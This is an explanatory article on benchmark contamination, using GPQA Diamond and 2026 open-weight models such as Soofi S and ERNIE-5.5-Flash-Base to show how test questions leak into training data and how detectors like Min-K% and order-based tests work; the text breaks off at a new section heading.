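# Benchmark scores when training data cannot be checked: open-weight models released after the benchmark

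## Why a model released after a benchmark may have seen its questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. An evaluator gives the questions to a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time, and reports the percentage it answers correctly. The questions are usually a sample, and the score is evidence of a broader ability, such as solving graduate-level chemistry problems.

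That inference assumes that the questions were not in the model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working out every answer and the other by looking at the answer key. Their scores don't show which student used the key. A school can try to find out, but an evaluator cannot check the training data of most open-weight models because their developers do not publish it.

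Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data, whether verbatim or reworded. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (Sun, Zhan and Gales, 2026) defines it by comparing a model trained on some body of text with another trained on the same text plus part of the benchmark. Training on the added items raises the probability that the contaminated model assigns to their correct answers, which raises its score. The exposed fraction, α, is the share of the benchmark used in training, from 0 for a clean model to 1 for a model trained on every item. An evaluator without access to the training data knows neither α nor which items were used.

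Suppose an evaluator downloads a model released in 2026, with undisclosed training data, and scores it on GPQA Diamond. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that has been public since 2023. Experts wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, while skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Diamond is the hardest subset, made up of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts did not. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%, and one question changes the score by about half a point. According to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, Diamond is part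 of a main set of 448 questions, which is part of an extended set of 546. A model trained on the main set has therefore been trained on every Diamond question.

GPQA's questions are designed so that their answers are hard to look up, but this gives no protection once the questions and answers are themselves on the web.

### What goes into a model and what a developer releases

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make each next piece of text slightly more probable. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example questions with good answers and by using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement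 learning, the model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make responses like the well-graded ones more likely.

Pretraining and post-training are not cleanly separated, so exam-style questions with answers can reach a model well before post-training begins. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a base model with 31.6 billion parameters. Its pretraining used about 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of varied text, then about 6.6 trillion tokens of more selective material, which included instruction and reasoning data.

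Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so an evaluator can run the model, retrain it and inspect every parameter. The developer of an open-data model also publishes the training data in a form that others can search. Droste and colleagues complain that most open releases provide only weights, with little information about the data beyond a total token count.

Having all of a model's parameters doesn't reveal which documents it was trained on, because training leaves no list of them. Each document slightly changes a great many parameters, and later documents change the same ones again. Soofi S had more than 800 tokens of training text for every parameter, so its parameters cannot hold a full copy of the text. A model can reproduce some passages word for word but not others, and even a reproduced passage need not be traceable to a single source. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan,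 Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that models can also combine several partly overlapping texts into one memory, under the name "mosaic memory". An evaluator therefore has to look for traces of exposure in how the model behaves.

### Which dates matter

Four dates help show whether a benchmark could have been in a model's training data: the benchmark's publication, the pretraining cutoff, the post-training cutoff, and the model's release. A cutoff is the date after which no data entered that stage of training. Outsiders can usually verify the publication and release dates, but they mostly have to rely on the developer's word for the cutoffs.

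A model released before a benchmark was published cannot have learned the questions from that publication. This is the only firm conclusion that the order of the two dates supports, and it has limits. It applies to a particular file of parameters, so an updated version under the same name must be dated separately. It doesn't rule out exposure to questions that circulated privately before publication. Some benchmarks also collect questions that were already public, for example from old competitions, and for these the relevant date is when the questions first appeared.

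If the model came out after the benchmark, the order of the two dates excludes nothing. It doesn't establish exposure either. Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four base models released in 2026 on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, let it keep writing past its answer, and checked whether it went on to produce other test questions that were nowhere in the prompt. A match counted only if the question, its options or context, and the reference answer were all there. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out 34.6% of GPQA's main set in this way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out none of it. Both models came out years after GPQA, so the calendar could not have told them apart. (The zero is weaker evidence than the 34.6%. As Qin and colleagues point out, finding no match does not establish that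 the data were clean.)

A stated pretraining cutoff helps show whether a model could have seen a benchmark's questions during pretraining, but not during post-training. The model card for NVIDIA's *nemotron 3 ultra 550b a55b* (2026) lists a cutoff of September 2025 for pretraining data and May 2026 for post-training data. The model was released on 4 June 2026. If both cutoffs are accurate, the following holds for benchmarks of new questions, depending on when they appear.

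| Benchmark published | Could pretraining data include it? | Could post-training data include it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (GPQA) | Yes | Yes |
| January 2026 | No | Yes |
| July 2026 | No | No |

An evaluator who looked only at the September cutoff would wrongly conclude that the model could not have seen the January benchmark. NVIDIA publishes training data for this model family, so an evaluator who suspects exposure can search it. In the GPQA Diamond case there is no training data to search, and the dates don't help either, because the questions had been public for at least two years when the model came out. Only a cutoff before their publication, at every stage of training, would rule out exposure.

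### How the questions get in

The most familiar route is a web crawl. Someone posts benchmark questions and answers in a code repository or forum, and a crawler collects the page. Gan and colleagues recount that Dodge and colleagues found benchmark examples in C4, a widely used crawl dataset, as early as 2021. In other cases, a model may have seen more than scattered examples. In one output, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a question from OpenBookQA, a school-science benchmark, and then wrote out the questions that follow it in the test set, in order; 14 of the next 15 matched completely. This suggests that the training data included a whole test file, though it's unclear whether a crawler collected the file or a person added it.

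Reworded and translated copies of benchmark questions can enter training data by mistake. The best-documented case for GPQA is Soofi S. Its team was building a collection of reworded questions from the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks. GPQA has no training portion, but Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, labels its only file "train" by default, and the team's software relied on that label. As a result, reworded GPQA items, including Diamond items, ended up in the selective later part of pretraining, in both English and machine-translated German. The same mistake let in three other benchmarks.

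The score on Diamond rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 during that phase, with no jump when the contaminated data was added. Other scores rose too, including a gain of 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The team did not notice the contamination. Outsiders found the copies by reading the published dataset, which they could not have done if the team had released only the weights. Droste and colleagues then withdrew the GPQA results and explained what had happened. They give no comparison run without the copies, so nobody can say how much of the 11-point rise the copies caused.

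Such mistakes spread further when developers reuse fine-tuning sets. Most developers download at least some of their example answers from collections that others have assembled. Anyone who fine-tuned a model on the Soofi team's collection before it was corrected would have trained on GPQA items, even if they had never used GPQA itself.

Test questions can also enter a model's training data through reinforcement learning, which needs problems whose answers a program can check, and benchmarks supply such problems. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open-data model. Among its reinforcement-learning problems they found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a tool the developers built to find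 and remove benchmark items. They used it mainly on the late part of pretraining, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, but the puzzles were added at a later stage. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

A model can also benefit from a benchmark's questions indirectly. Developers often train a model (the student) on answers generated by a stronger one (the teacher). If the teacher trained on the benchmark, some of its gain can pass to the student, even when the answers are about something else. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers on GPQA's main set, had them respond to general-purpose prompts unrelated to GPQA, and trained students on those responses alone. One student, Gemma-4B, rose from 29.29% to 35.86% on GPQA Diamond, answering 13 more of the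 198 questions correctly.

Training on any teacher's answers might raise a student's score, so Mansurov and colleagues ran a control on their smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B. It answered ten more questions correctly after learning from a teacher that had trained on GPQA, but did not improve with a teacher that had not. When the teachers produced only sequences of numbers, the difference between the two kinds of teacher shrank to three questions, too few to support a conclusion. The models and the test are small, and the size of the effect in larger models is unknown. The result still matters to an evaluator, because searching the student's training data would not find any GPQA question, even reworded.

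Finally, a developer may start from somebody else's base model. Even if a small company carefully checks the data it uses for post-training and releases the result under a new name, the model retains whatever the base model absorbed. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) lists experiments in which reinforcement learning brought large gains in mathematics to Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, with very few labelled examples and in some cases with random rewards. The same methods did not work on Llama or OLMo models. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the gains presumably drew on something already in the base model, likely including memorised test problems. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), Qwen2.5 models are good at reconstructing the missing ends of older mathematics test problems,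 while a Llama 3 model scores near zero at this.

The Soofi and Olmo cases are known in such detail because both teams published their training data. That detail is not evidence that open-data models are more contaminated than others. When a company keeps its training data private, nobody outside can check it, and the evaluator with the 2026 model has only what its developer chooses to disclose.

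### Exposure, effect and meaning

People arguing about contamination often conflate three questions: whether the model saw the item in training, whether that changed its score, and whether the score still measures the ability being tested. Answering one may not answer the others.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 155 of the 448 questions in GPQA's main set, each with its correct answer, according to counts calculated from the percentages that Qin and colleagues report. When the researchers tested it in the ordinary way, it answered 118 of those 155 correctly (76%) and 147 of the other 293 (50%). Exposure evidently does not guarantee a correct response, since the model got 37 questions wrong that it could recite along with the answer. Nor did exposure necessarily produce all 118 correct responses, since the model would probably have solved some of those questions anyway. Sun and colleagues make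 the same distinction between items that are easy for a model and hard items that it has memorised. They say that after contamination the model fits both closely, and its confidence alone does not separate them. The gap between 76% and 50% suggests that exposure raised the score, but it does not measure the effect, because the recited questions may have been easier and the model may have seen some of the others too.

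A score can stop measuring the intended ability even if no test item has leaked. Training may teach a model a benchmark's typical patterns, for instance through soft contamination, where training items are equivalent to test items but share little of their wording. The model can then do well on new questions of the familiar kind but do worse when the names and numbers are changed. Angulo and colleagues, who classify contamination by the safeguard each type defeats, treat reliance on familiar patterns as changing what the score measures rather than inflating it.

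They also hold that prior access counts as contamination only when it lets a model get its score by some means other than the ability the score is supposed to measure. For GPQA Diamond, that ability is working through difficult scientific problems the model has not seen before. Training on a chemistry textbook is fair preparation for that, unlike training on a copy of one of the benchmark's questions with its answer.

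## Checking the developer's records

Before testing a model, an evaluator can read what its developer has published about the training data. For a 2026 model, this usually means a technical report and a model card, the shorter description that accompanies the download. Some developers also list their datasets or state that they removed benchmark questions. If a developer admits in any of these documents to training on the benchmark, the evaluator knows the model has seen it. Otherwise, the evaluator needs to look closely at the details of what the developer disclosed.

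### Technical reports and model cards

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 23 April 2026, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026). The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes more than 32 trillion tokens of pretraining data and lists the main kinds of text as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, with priority for scientific papers and technical reports. DeepSeek also enlarged the multilingual part of the data and, late in pretraining, added examples of models acting as agents.

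An evaluator can't tell from these categories whether GPQA was in the data, because the web pages could include copies of GPQA questions and the scientific papers could print some of them in an appendix.

The report is more useful on the data's history. DeepSeek built the V4 data on top of the data for its previous model, DeepSeek-V3, and largely kept the same preprocessing. An evaluator also has to read the V3 report, because a benchmark file in the older data could have carried over.

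According to DeepSeek's model card, post-training began with separate expert models for different domains, trained using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The company then combined their abilities in one model through distillation, in which a model learns to imitate others. The final model could therefore have benefited from any benchmark question that one of the experts trained on, and we can't tell from the procedure which questions, if any, those were.

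An evaluator has more records to check when a company starts from another company's weights. Composer 2.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor, began as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor pretrained it further on a large dataset of code and then applied reinforcement learning. The article lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed. An evaluator would need complete records from both companies to rule out exposure.

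Model cards can also contain mistakes. The card for Soofi S, Soofi-Project's *Soofi-S-Base*, has two overviews of the training data that disagree. The first gives about 25 trillion tokens and a training start in April 2026, while the second gives 26.68 trillion tokens and a start on 24 March. Both put the knowledge cutoff at the end of 2025. Someone probably left an old draft in place, and the discrepancy is harmless in itself. But an evaluator who used that cutoff to argue that a benchmark from early 2026 was not in the training data would be relying on the same unrevised page.

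### What "we decontaminated" covers

Many developers state that they decontaminated their training data, meaning that they removed benchmark items before training. The usual method looks for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens, that a training document shares with a benchmark question. Take n = 8 and this invented question:

*Which gas is released when zinc reacts with dilute hydrochloric acid at room temperature?*

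1. The program removes capitals and punctuation and splits the question into words. There are 14.
2. It lists every run of eight consecutive words. A text of L words has L − n + 1 runs, so this question has seven. The first is "which gas is released when zinc reacts with".
3. It looks for these runs in every training document.
4. It deletes any document that contains at least one of them, or passes the document on for a closer check.

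A forum post that quotes the question exactly contains all seven runs, so the program catches it. But a training document might read, "Someone drops zinc into dilute hydrochloric acid at room temperature. What gas forms? Hydrogen." The longest run it shares with the benchmark question is "dilute hydrochloric acid at room temperature", which has only six words, so the document and its answer stay in the training data. The program would also miss a German translation, which would share no runs with the question.

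All seven runs contain the word "reacts", so replacing that one word with "combines" breaks them all. In general, breaking every run takes at least L/n word changes, rounded down. For a 60-word question, that is seven, and a model asked to paraphrase the question will usually change more.

Lowering n to six would catch the reworded zinc question. It would also delete any textbook page containing the unrelated sentence "Iron dissolves slowly in dilute hydrochloric acid at room temperature". Developers who want to keep such pages in their training data have a reason not to set n too low.

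Some pipelines add a second step to reduce such false alarms. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes an auditable way of training medical models. Its pipeline first flags every training sample that shares a run of eight tokens with a benchmark prompt, then aligns the two texts token by token to discard chance overlaps while still catching light rewordings. However, a rewording that shares no run of eight tokens with the prompt never reaches the second step.

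A statement of this kind also covers only the benchmarks that the developer looked for. The MeditronFO pipeline screened for the eight benchmarks used to evaluate the model, and GPQA was not one of them. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing pretraining data, describes its data as "contamination-free" after screening for nine benchmarks, which also did not include GPQA. That description holds at most for close copies of items from those nine. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 evaluation datasets*, a list of benchmarks to remove from the post-training data of a small open model, does include GPQA Diamond and specifies that the filter should use the question text, but an evaluator could not cite it as evidence about pretraining.

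Developers often report the result as a share of their documents. This share can be very small even when the exposed fraction α is large, because a single document could hold all 198 Diamond questions. The FLUX filter removed 243 of about 62 million documents, or roughly four in a million, but those 243 documents matched 517 benchmark items.

Text written by other models is harder to screen. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) describes training on textbooks that a model wrote using retrieved documents. The developers ran their filter on both the source documents and the finished books. For the benchmarks in their main comparison, it flagged 12,825 source records and removed 579 books. A developer who downloads finished books may not have the sources, and can then filter only the books.

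Neither check covers what the writing model learned in its own training. If it memorised a GPQA question, it could write the same problem in different words, and an n-gram filter would miss it. *RQA dataset*, by Corneil and Tramel, describes a large collection of graduate-level science questions that NVIDIA generated while preparing the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Nano. Such questions are a legitimate way to teach scientific reasoning, and there is no evidence that they copy GPQA, but a reworded GPQA item would be hard to spot among them. A filter would also miss the indirect gain that Mansurov and colleagues' student models got from teachers exposed to the benchmark.

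A developer can filter bought or licensed data, but outsiders usually cannot check the result. Soofi S was trained partly on a licensed archive of 916 German newspapers and trade publications. Droste and colleagues report that the archive supplied 1.3% of the tokens in the first phase, but they do not redistribute the text. Newspapers are unlikely to contain GPQA questions, but exam-style problems from a commercial supplier would be more likely to, and a similar licence could keep those private too.

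### Searching open training data

If the developer publishes the training data, an evaluator can search it for the benchmark questions. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) needed historical texts that a model had not seen, so they used a digital archive of Black writing with 20,686 documents. They searched the entire published training set of the model OLMo-2 for every sentence in the archive. They labelled a document as seen if its sentences produced at least 100 matches, and about 21% of the documents met that threshold. They restricted this work to OLMo-2 because they knew of no reliable way to detect pretraining data across models.

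To check the labels, Sui and colleagues gave OLMo-2 the first 20 sentences of each of 1,000 documents and had it continue them. As expected, its continuations were closer to the original text for the seen documents than for the others, but only slightly, with an average similarity of 0.301 against 0.278.

Their threshold would not work for a benchmark because it favours long documents. The documents counted as seen averaged about 6,700 tokens, and the others about 1,900. A three-sentence benchmark question would have to appear in full in 34 training documents to reach 100 matches, although far fewer copies might affect a score. Someone searching for GPQA should look up each question separately and read every match.

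Searching trillions of words takes an index. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* uses an FM-index, a compressed form of a text in which a program can look up any exact string without reading the text from start to finish. Its public bulletin covers 24 benchmarks and gives the percentage of entries classed as "dirty", meaning that the search found their text in a given corpus. The corpora include DCLM-baseline, an open training set, and six releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. These are some of the rates, in per cent:

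| Benchmark | DCLM-baseline | Crawl, April 2025 | Crawl, May 2025 | Crawl, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 28.4 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 |

The rate for GSM8K went from 0.7% to 74.2% and then down to 7.3% in three consecutive Common Crawl releases. A single page with most of the test set on it could cause a jump like that. An evaluator would therefore need to know which releases a developer used and which pages remained after filtering, not just that the developer used Common Crawl in 2025.

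The search found at most 2.7% of GPQA's questions, or roughly a dozen, in any one of the six crawls. Even if no question appeared in two crawls, together they would cover only 8.5% of the benchmark. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, the Baidu model from Qin and colleagues' experiments, wrote out 34.6% of GPQA's main set. These crawls cannot explain that unless the search missed many altered copies. Other crawls might, but a copy of the dataset itself seems a more likely source.

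People who submit a question-answering benchmark to Infini-gram mini are asked to supply the question field, so a match, which is labeled "dirty", may be a question that appears online without its answer. Finding a question in Common Crawl also does not show that any particular model trained on it.

If a search of a model's published training data finds nothing, the evaluator can rule out exact copies only in the part that the developer published. That part may still contain rewordings, translations, or copies with formulas in a different notation. Differences in notation are a real concern for physics and chemistry questions. Comparing texts by meaning can find some of these altered copies, but someone then has to judge whether each near match is the same question. For an open-weight model without published data, searching Common Crawl only shows whether the questions were easy to collect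 from the web.

An evaluator can also look up contamination that others have found. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiles reports from a community database. A missing entry means little, especially for a new model, because nobody may have checked yet.

### How outsiders found GPQA in Soofi S

In the July 2026 case of Soofi S, the reworded GPQA items were in a collection called QA-base, which made up about 0.05% of the data pool for the later part of pretraining. The team described QA-base as reworded training portions of standard benchmarks, and believed this was accurate. GPQA has no training portion, so an evaluator who knew only this description would have concluded that GPQA was absent.

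Outsiders pointed out the items shortly after the release. Droste and colleagues then confirmed the finding, audited the rest of QA-base, and found that TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks had entered through the same error. The team had reported no scores on these three, but it named them so that nobody would mistake later scores on them for ability. It also removed GPQA from its averages for every model in the comparison and published a corrected dataset. The first version of the report had listed GPQA among its "held-out" benchmarks, a label that usually means the developer kept them out of training.

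If the team had released only the weights, the copies would probably have gone unnoticed. The team's own monitoring had not detected them, so the team could not have disclosed them, and outsiders would have had even less information. Outsiders could have tested the model's behaviour for signs of exposure, but they would have had no particular reason to suspect GPQA, and they would have been looking for traces of reworded text in a tiny part of the data.

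The team now checks every dataset against a list of approved training portions based on the original publications, which addresses the cause of the problem. It also screens the final training data for n-gram overlap with the benchmarks it uses for evaluation. That screening would have helped little in this case, because the copies were reworded or in German and three of the four affected benchmarks were not in the team's evaluation suite.

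Droste and colleagues write that the model card documents the incident, but at least one version of the base model's card, from Soofi-Project, does not mention GPQA. Someone who read only that card would not learn of the problem. It helps to read the report, the dataset card and the model card together and to note the date of each.

Developers sometimes find and disclose contamination themselves. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* announces a model that the company trained jointly with SpaceXAI. Cursor says in a footnote that it left its own benchmark, CursorBench, out of the results because an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data and given Grok 4.5 an advantage. Cursor has removed that data for future models and is working on a larger update to the benchmark.

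Cursor was unusually well placed to notice because it owned the code and the benchmark and helped train the model, but it still describes the exact impact as unclear. A developer that accidentally trains on someone else's benchmark may never find out.

### Transparency rankings and legal duties

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in the 2025 edition, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Even a high score would not show that a model's training data was free of a particular benchmark, because the index rates how well a company describes its data. Soofi S's description was very detailed but wrong on the one point that mattered for GPQA.

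The European Union's AI Act requires developers who offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. Developers must name the large public datasets they used, where "large" means more than 3% of all public data of that type, such as text. A general description is enough for smaller datasets. GPQA, with a few hundred questions, falls far below this threshold, as would QA-base.

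Developers must also list the web domains from which they collected the most content. A site that hosts a copy of GPQA, such as GitHub, might well be on the list, but the summary would not identify the files. An evaluator could read a complete and accurate summary and still not know whether the model had trained on GPQA. The entry on synthetic data, where developers are to name the commercially available models that generated the data, may be more useful because an evaluator would at least know which other models' records to read.

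## Choosing a contamination detector

If the developer's records don't show whether a model trained on particular benchmark questions, an evaluator can use a contamination detector, a procedure that infers this from the model's behaviour. Most detectors rely on the fact that pretraining and fine-tuning raise the probability a model assigns to the text used, so the model should predict a question it trained on better than a comparable new one. But a model also predicts some new questions well, because they are simple or resemble other text it trained on. Every detector needs some way to allow for this.

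Detectors also differ in the access they need. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only the text the model writes. Grey-box access adds the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, and white-box access adds the parameters. Open weights give an evaluator all three. The labels vary between papers, and several methods described as "black-box" need token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

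Some detectors are statistical tests. A test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the model did not train on the benchmark, and produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis were true. Other detectors only produce a score, which is hard to interpret unless the evaluator knows what scores the detector gives to items the model did not train on.

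### Likelihood scores

The simplest detector measures how well a model predicts a question's text. The evaluator feeds in the question and reads off, for each token, the probability that the model gave it on the basis of the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the loss is

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pɴ) / N

A low loss counts as evidence of exposure. The evaluator chooses a threshold and labels every text with a loss below it as seen. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. But Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Dataset Inference* that simple and predictable text gets a low loss even if the model never trained on it.

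One correction, the zlib ratio, divides the text's perplexity by its size in bits after compression with zlib, a file-compression program. Repetitive text has low perplexity but also compresses well, so dividing by its small compressed size offsets some of the low perplexity. Another correction compares the loss with that of a reference model that has not seen the text. For GPQA, a model released before the benchmark could serve as the reference, but an older model may also predict advanced science less well for reasons unrelated to exposure.

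Min-K% Prob, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, introduced, looks only at the tokens that the model found most surprising. Their hypothesis is that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probability, while a seen text contains fewer. The score is the average log probability of the lowest k% of tokens:

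Min-K% = (sum of log p over the lowest k% of tokens) / (number of those tokens)

Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 and settled on 20. The following example uses invented probabilities for a ten-word text in which each word is one token.

| | Which | gas | is | released | when | zinc | reacts | with | dilute | acid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
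| After exposure | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

With k = 20, the score averages the log probabilities of the two least likely tokens. Before training on the question, these are "gas" and "zinc", with natural logarithms of −3.91 and −3.22, so the score is −3.57. If training raises the probabilities of only those two tokens, the two least likely become "Which" and "gas", and the score rises to −2.65. The loss falls from 1.55 to 1.23, a much smaller change, because it also includes the eight tokens whose probabilities stayed the same.

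A low probability can have different causes, though. The model may have expected another word, or many words may have been plausible. Min-K%++, from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, adjusts for this by comparing each token with the alternatives:

z = (log p − μ) / σ

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probabilities of all possible next tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. The final score is the average of the lowest k% of these z values.

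Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a vocabulary of ten tokens and an actual next token that has a probability of 0.2 in two different contexts. In the first context, the other nine tokens share the remaining 0.8 equally, so the actual token is the most probable and z is 2.0. In the second, another token has a probability of 0.7 and the remaining eight share 0.1 equally, so z is −0.5. Min-K% would treat the two cases alike. Min-K%++ is based on the idea that training tends to make the actual token a local peak, more probable than its neighbours, even in text that is hard to predict. *Gap-K%* (2026) proposes a related score based on the gap between the actual token and the model's top prediction.

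All these scores need token probabilities, and Min-K%++ needs them for the whole vocabulary. None of them comes with a null hypothesis or a p-value. They assume that exposure changes a text's score more than ordinary differences between texts do, which is often false for pretraining data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) lists an AUC of 0.51 to 0.53 for Min-K% on web text from the Pile, an open training dataset. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random seen item above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is chance. The problem is worse for short texts, which have fewer tokens to average.

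An evaluator also has to decide which text to score. Pretraining on a page raises the probability of the whole page, including the question, while fine-tuning usually raises only the probability of the answer given the question. An evaluator who suspects fine-tuning should therefore score the answer.

### The order of the questions

A model that trained on a benchmark file may have learned the order of the questions as well as the questions themselves. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base seems to have done so, since it wrote out OpenBookQA questions in their test-set order. Oren, Meister and colleagues based a test on this effect in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023).

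1. The evaluator joins the questions in their published order into one long text and adds up the log probabilities of its tokens.
2. The evaluator shuffles the questions and repeats the calculation, m times in all.
3. The evaluator counts the shuffles that the model finds more probable than the published order. Call this number b.
4. The p-value is (b + 1) / (m + 1).

The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the dataset. If that is true and the published order is itself random, the published order is one more shuffle and is equally likely to take any rank among them. If two of 99 shuffles rank above the published order, the p-value is 3/100, or 0.03.

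This version can never produce a p-value below 1/(m + 1), so strong evidence takes an enormous number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore prefer a second version. It cuts the file into blocks of neighbouring questions and calculates for each block i

sᵢ = log p(block in published order) − average log p(block shuffled)

A one-sided t-test, which compares an average with the variation around it, then checks whether the average of sᵢ is above zero. The published order now only has to score higher than the average shuffle. In one experiment with a deliberately contaminated model, this version gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ from 50 blocks. The first version would have needed around a hundred billion shuffles to reach a p-value that small.

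Both versions assume exchangeability: before any training, every order of the questions is equally likely. A file that groups questions by topic violates this. One chemistry question makes the next one easier to predict, so even a model that never saw the file assigns the published order a higher probability than shuffled ones. Numbered questions and adjacent duplicates cause the same problem. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, were not exchangeable. To find such files, they ran the test on models that could not have seen MMLU and dropped any file that it flagged. One of these models was BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers from PubMed. Someone testing GPQA could do the same with a model that predates GPQA. A benchmark's creators can prevent the problem by shuffling the questions before publication, but shuffling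 them later does not fix the copies that others have already made.

The order test needs only token probabilities, and it is the only detector covered here with a mathematical guarantee on its false positive rate. However, it detects only verbatim copies in their original order, and it usually misses a file that appears only once in the training data. It also fails if a developer mixed the questions with other examples and shuffled everything. GPQA comes as three nested sets, so an evaluator would have to test the order of each file separately and account for the added chance of a false positive.

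### Comparing a benchmark with unseen text

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many texts instead of judging each text separately. Maini and colleagues designed it for copyright disputes in which an author suspects that a developer trained a model on their published books. The author's unpublished drafts show how the model responds to their writing when it has not seen it. For a benchmark, the equivalent would be unpublished questions by the same writers.

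1. The evaluator splits both the suspect set and the unseen set into halves, A and B.
2. For every text, the evaluator calculates a range of scores s₁, s₂ and so on, such as loss, zlib ratio, Min-K%, and changes in perplexity after adding typos or swapping in synonyms.
3. On the A halves, the evaluator fits a weighted sum, f = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, which should come out near 0 for suspect texts and near 1 for unseen ones.
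4. On the B halves, a one-sided t-test checks whether f is lower on average for the suspect texts.

The method fits a weighted sum of many scores because no single score worked on all 20 parts of the Pile that Maini and colleagues tried. The second pair of halves guards against overfitting, since such a sum can separate almost any two small sets it was fitted to.

The null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the suspect set, and Maini and colleagues reject it when the p-value falls below 0.1. The test needs token probabilities and, much harder to get, unseen texts from the same distribution as the suspect ones. Without such texts, it may detect some other difference between the two sets. Maini and colleagues demonstrated this problem with two sets of Wikipedia text, one newer than the other. Pythia, a family of open-data models, had trained on neither, but Min-K% Prob still separated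 them with an AUC of about 0.7, apparently because topics and style had changed over time.

So an evaluator can compare GPQA with science questions written in 2026 only if the new questions match the old ones in subject, difficulty, length and phrasing. The small size of GPQA Diamond is also a problem. It has 198 questions, and Maini and colleagues consider 1,000 texts enough for their method.

*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) tries to avoid the need for unpublished drafts by generating the unseen text. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested this method and several others in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*. They describe the procedure as follows.

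1. The evaluator cuts the suspect documents into snippets and divides them into two pools.
2. A small language model, the generator, trains on the first pool.
3. The evaluator cuts each snippet in the second pool into a beginning and an ending, and the generator writes a new ending for every beginning. The real endings form the suspect set, and the generated ones form the unseen set.
4. The evaluator trains two classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones. One gets only the text. The other also gets the suspect model's likelihood scores.
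5. A one-sided t-test checks whether the classifier with the extra scores separates the endings better.

The null hypothesis is that the likelihood scores add nothing to what can be learned from the text alone. The fourth step is important because generated text differs from human text in ways unrelated to exposure. In the method's original experiments, an ordinary t-test without this step gave p-values below 0.001 both for data the model had trained on and for data it had not. With the step, the p-value for the unseen data was 1.0.

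The method still assumes that the generator can write convincing endings after training on half the suspect data. This is plausible for a large archive of documents, but half of GPQA Diamond is 99 questions, which is very little to learn from.

### Adding examples from the same benchmark

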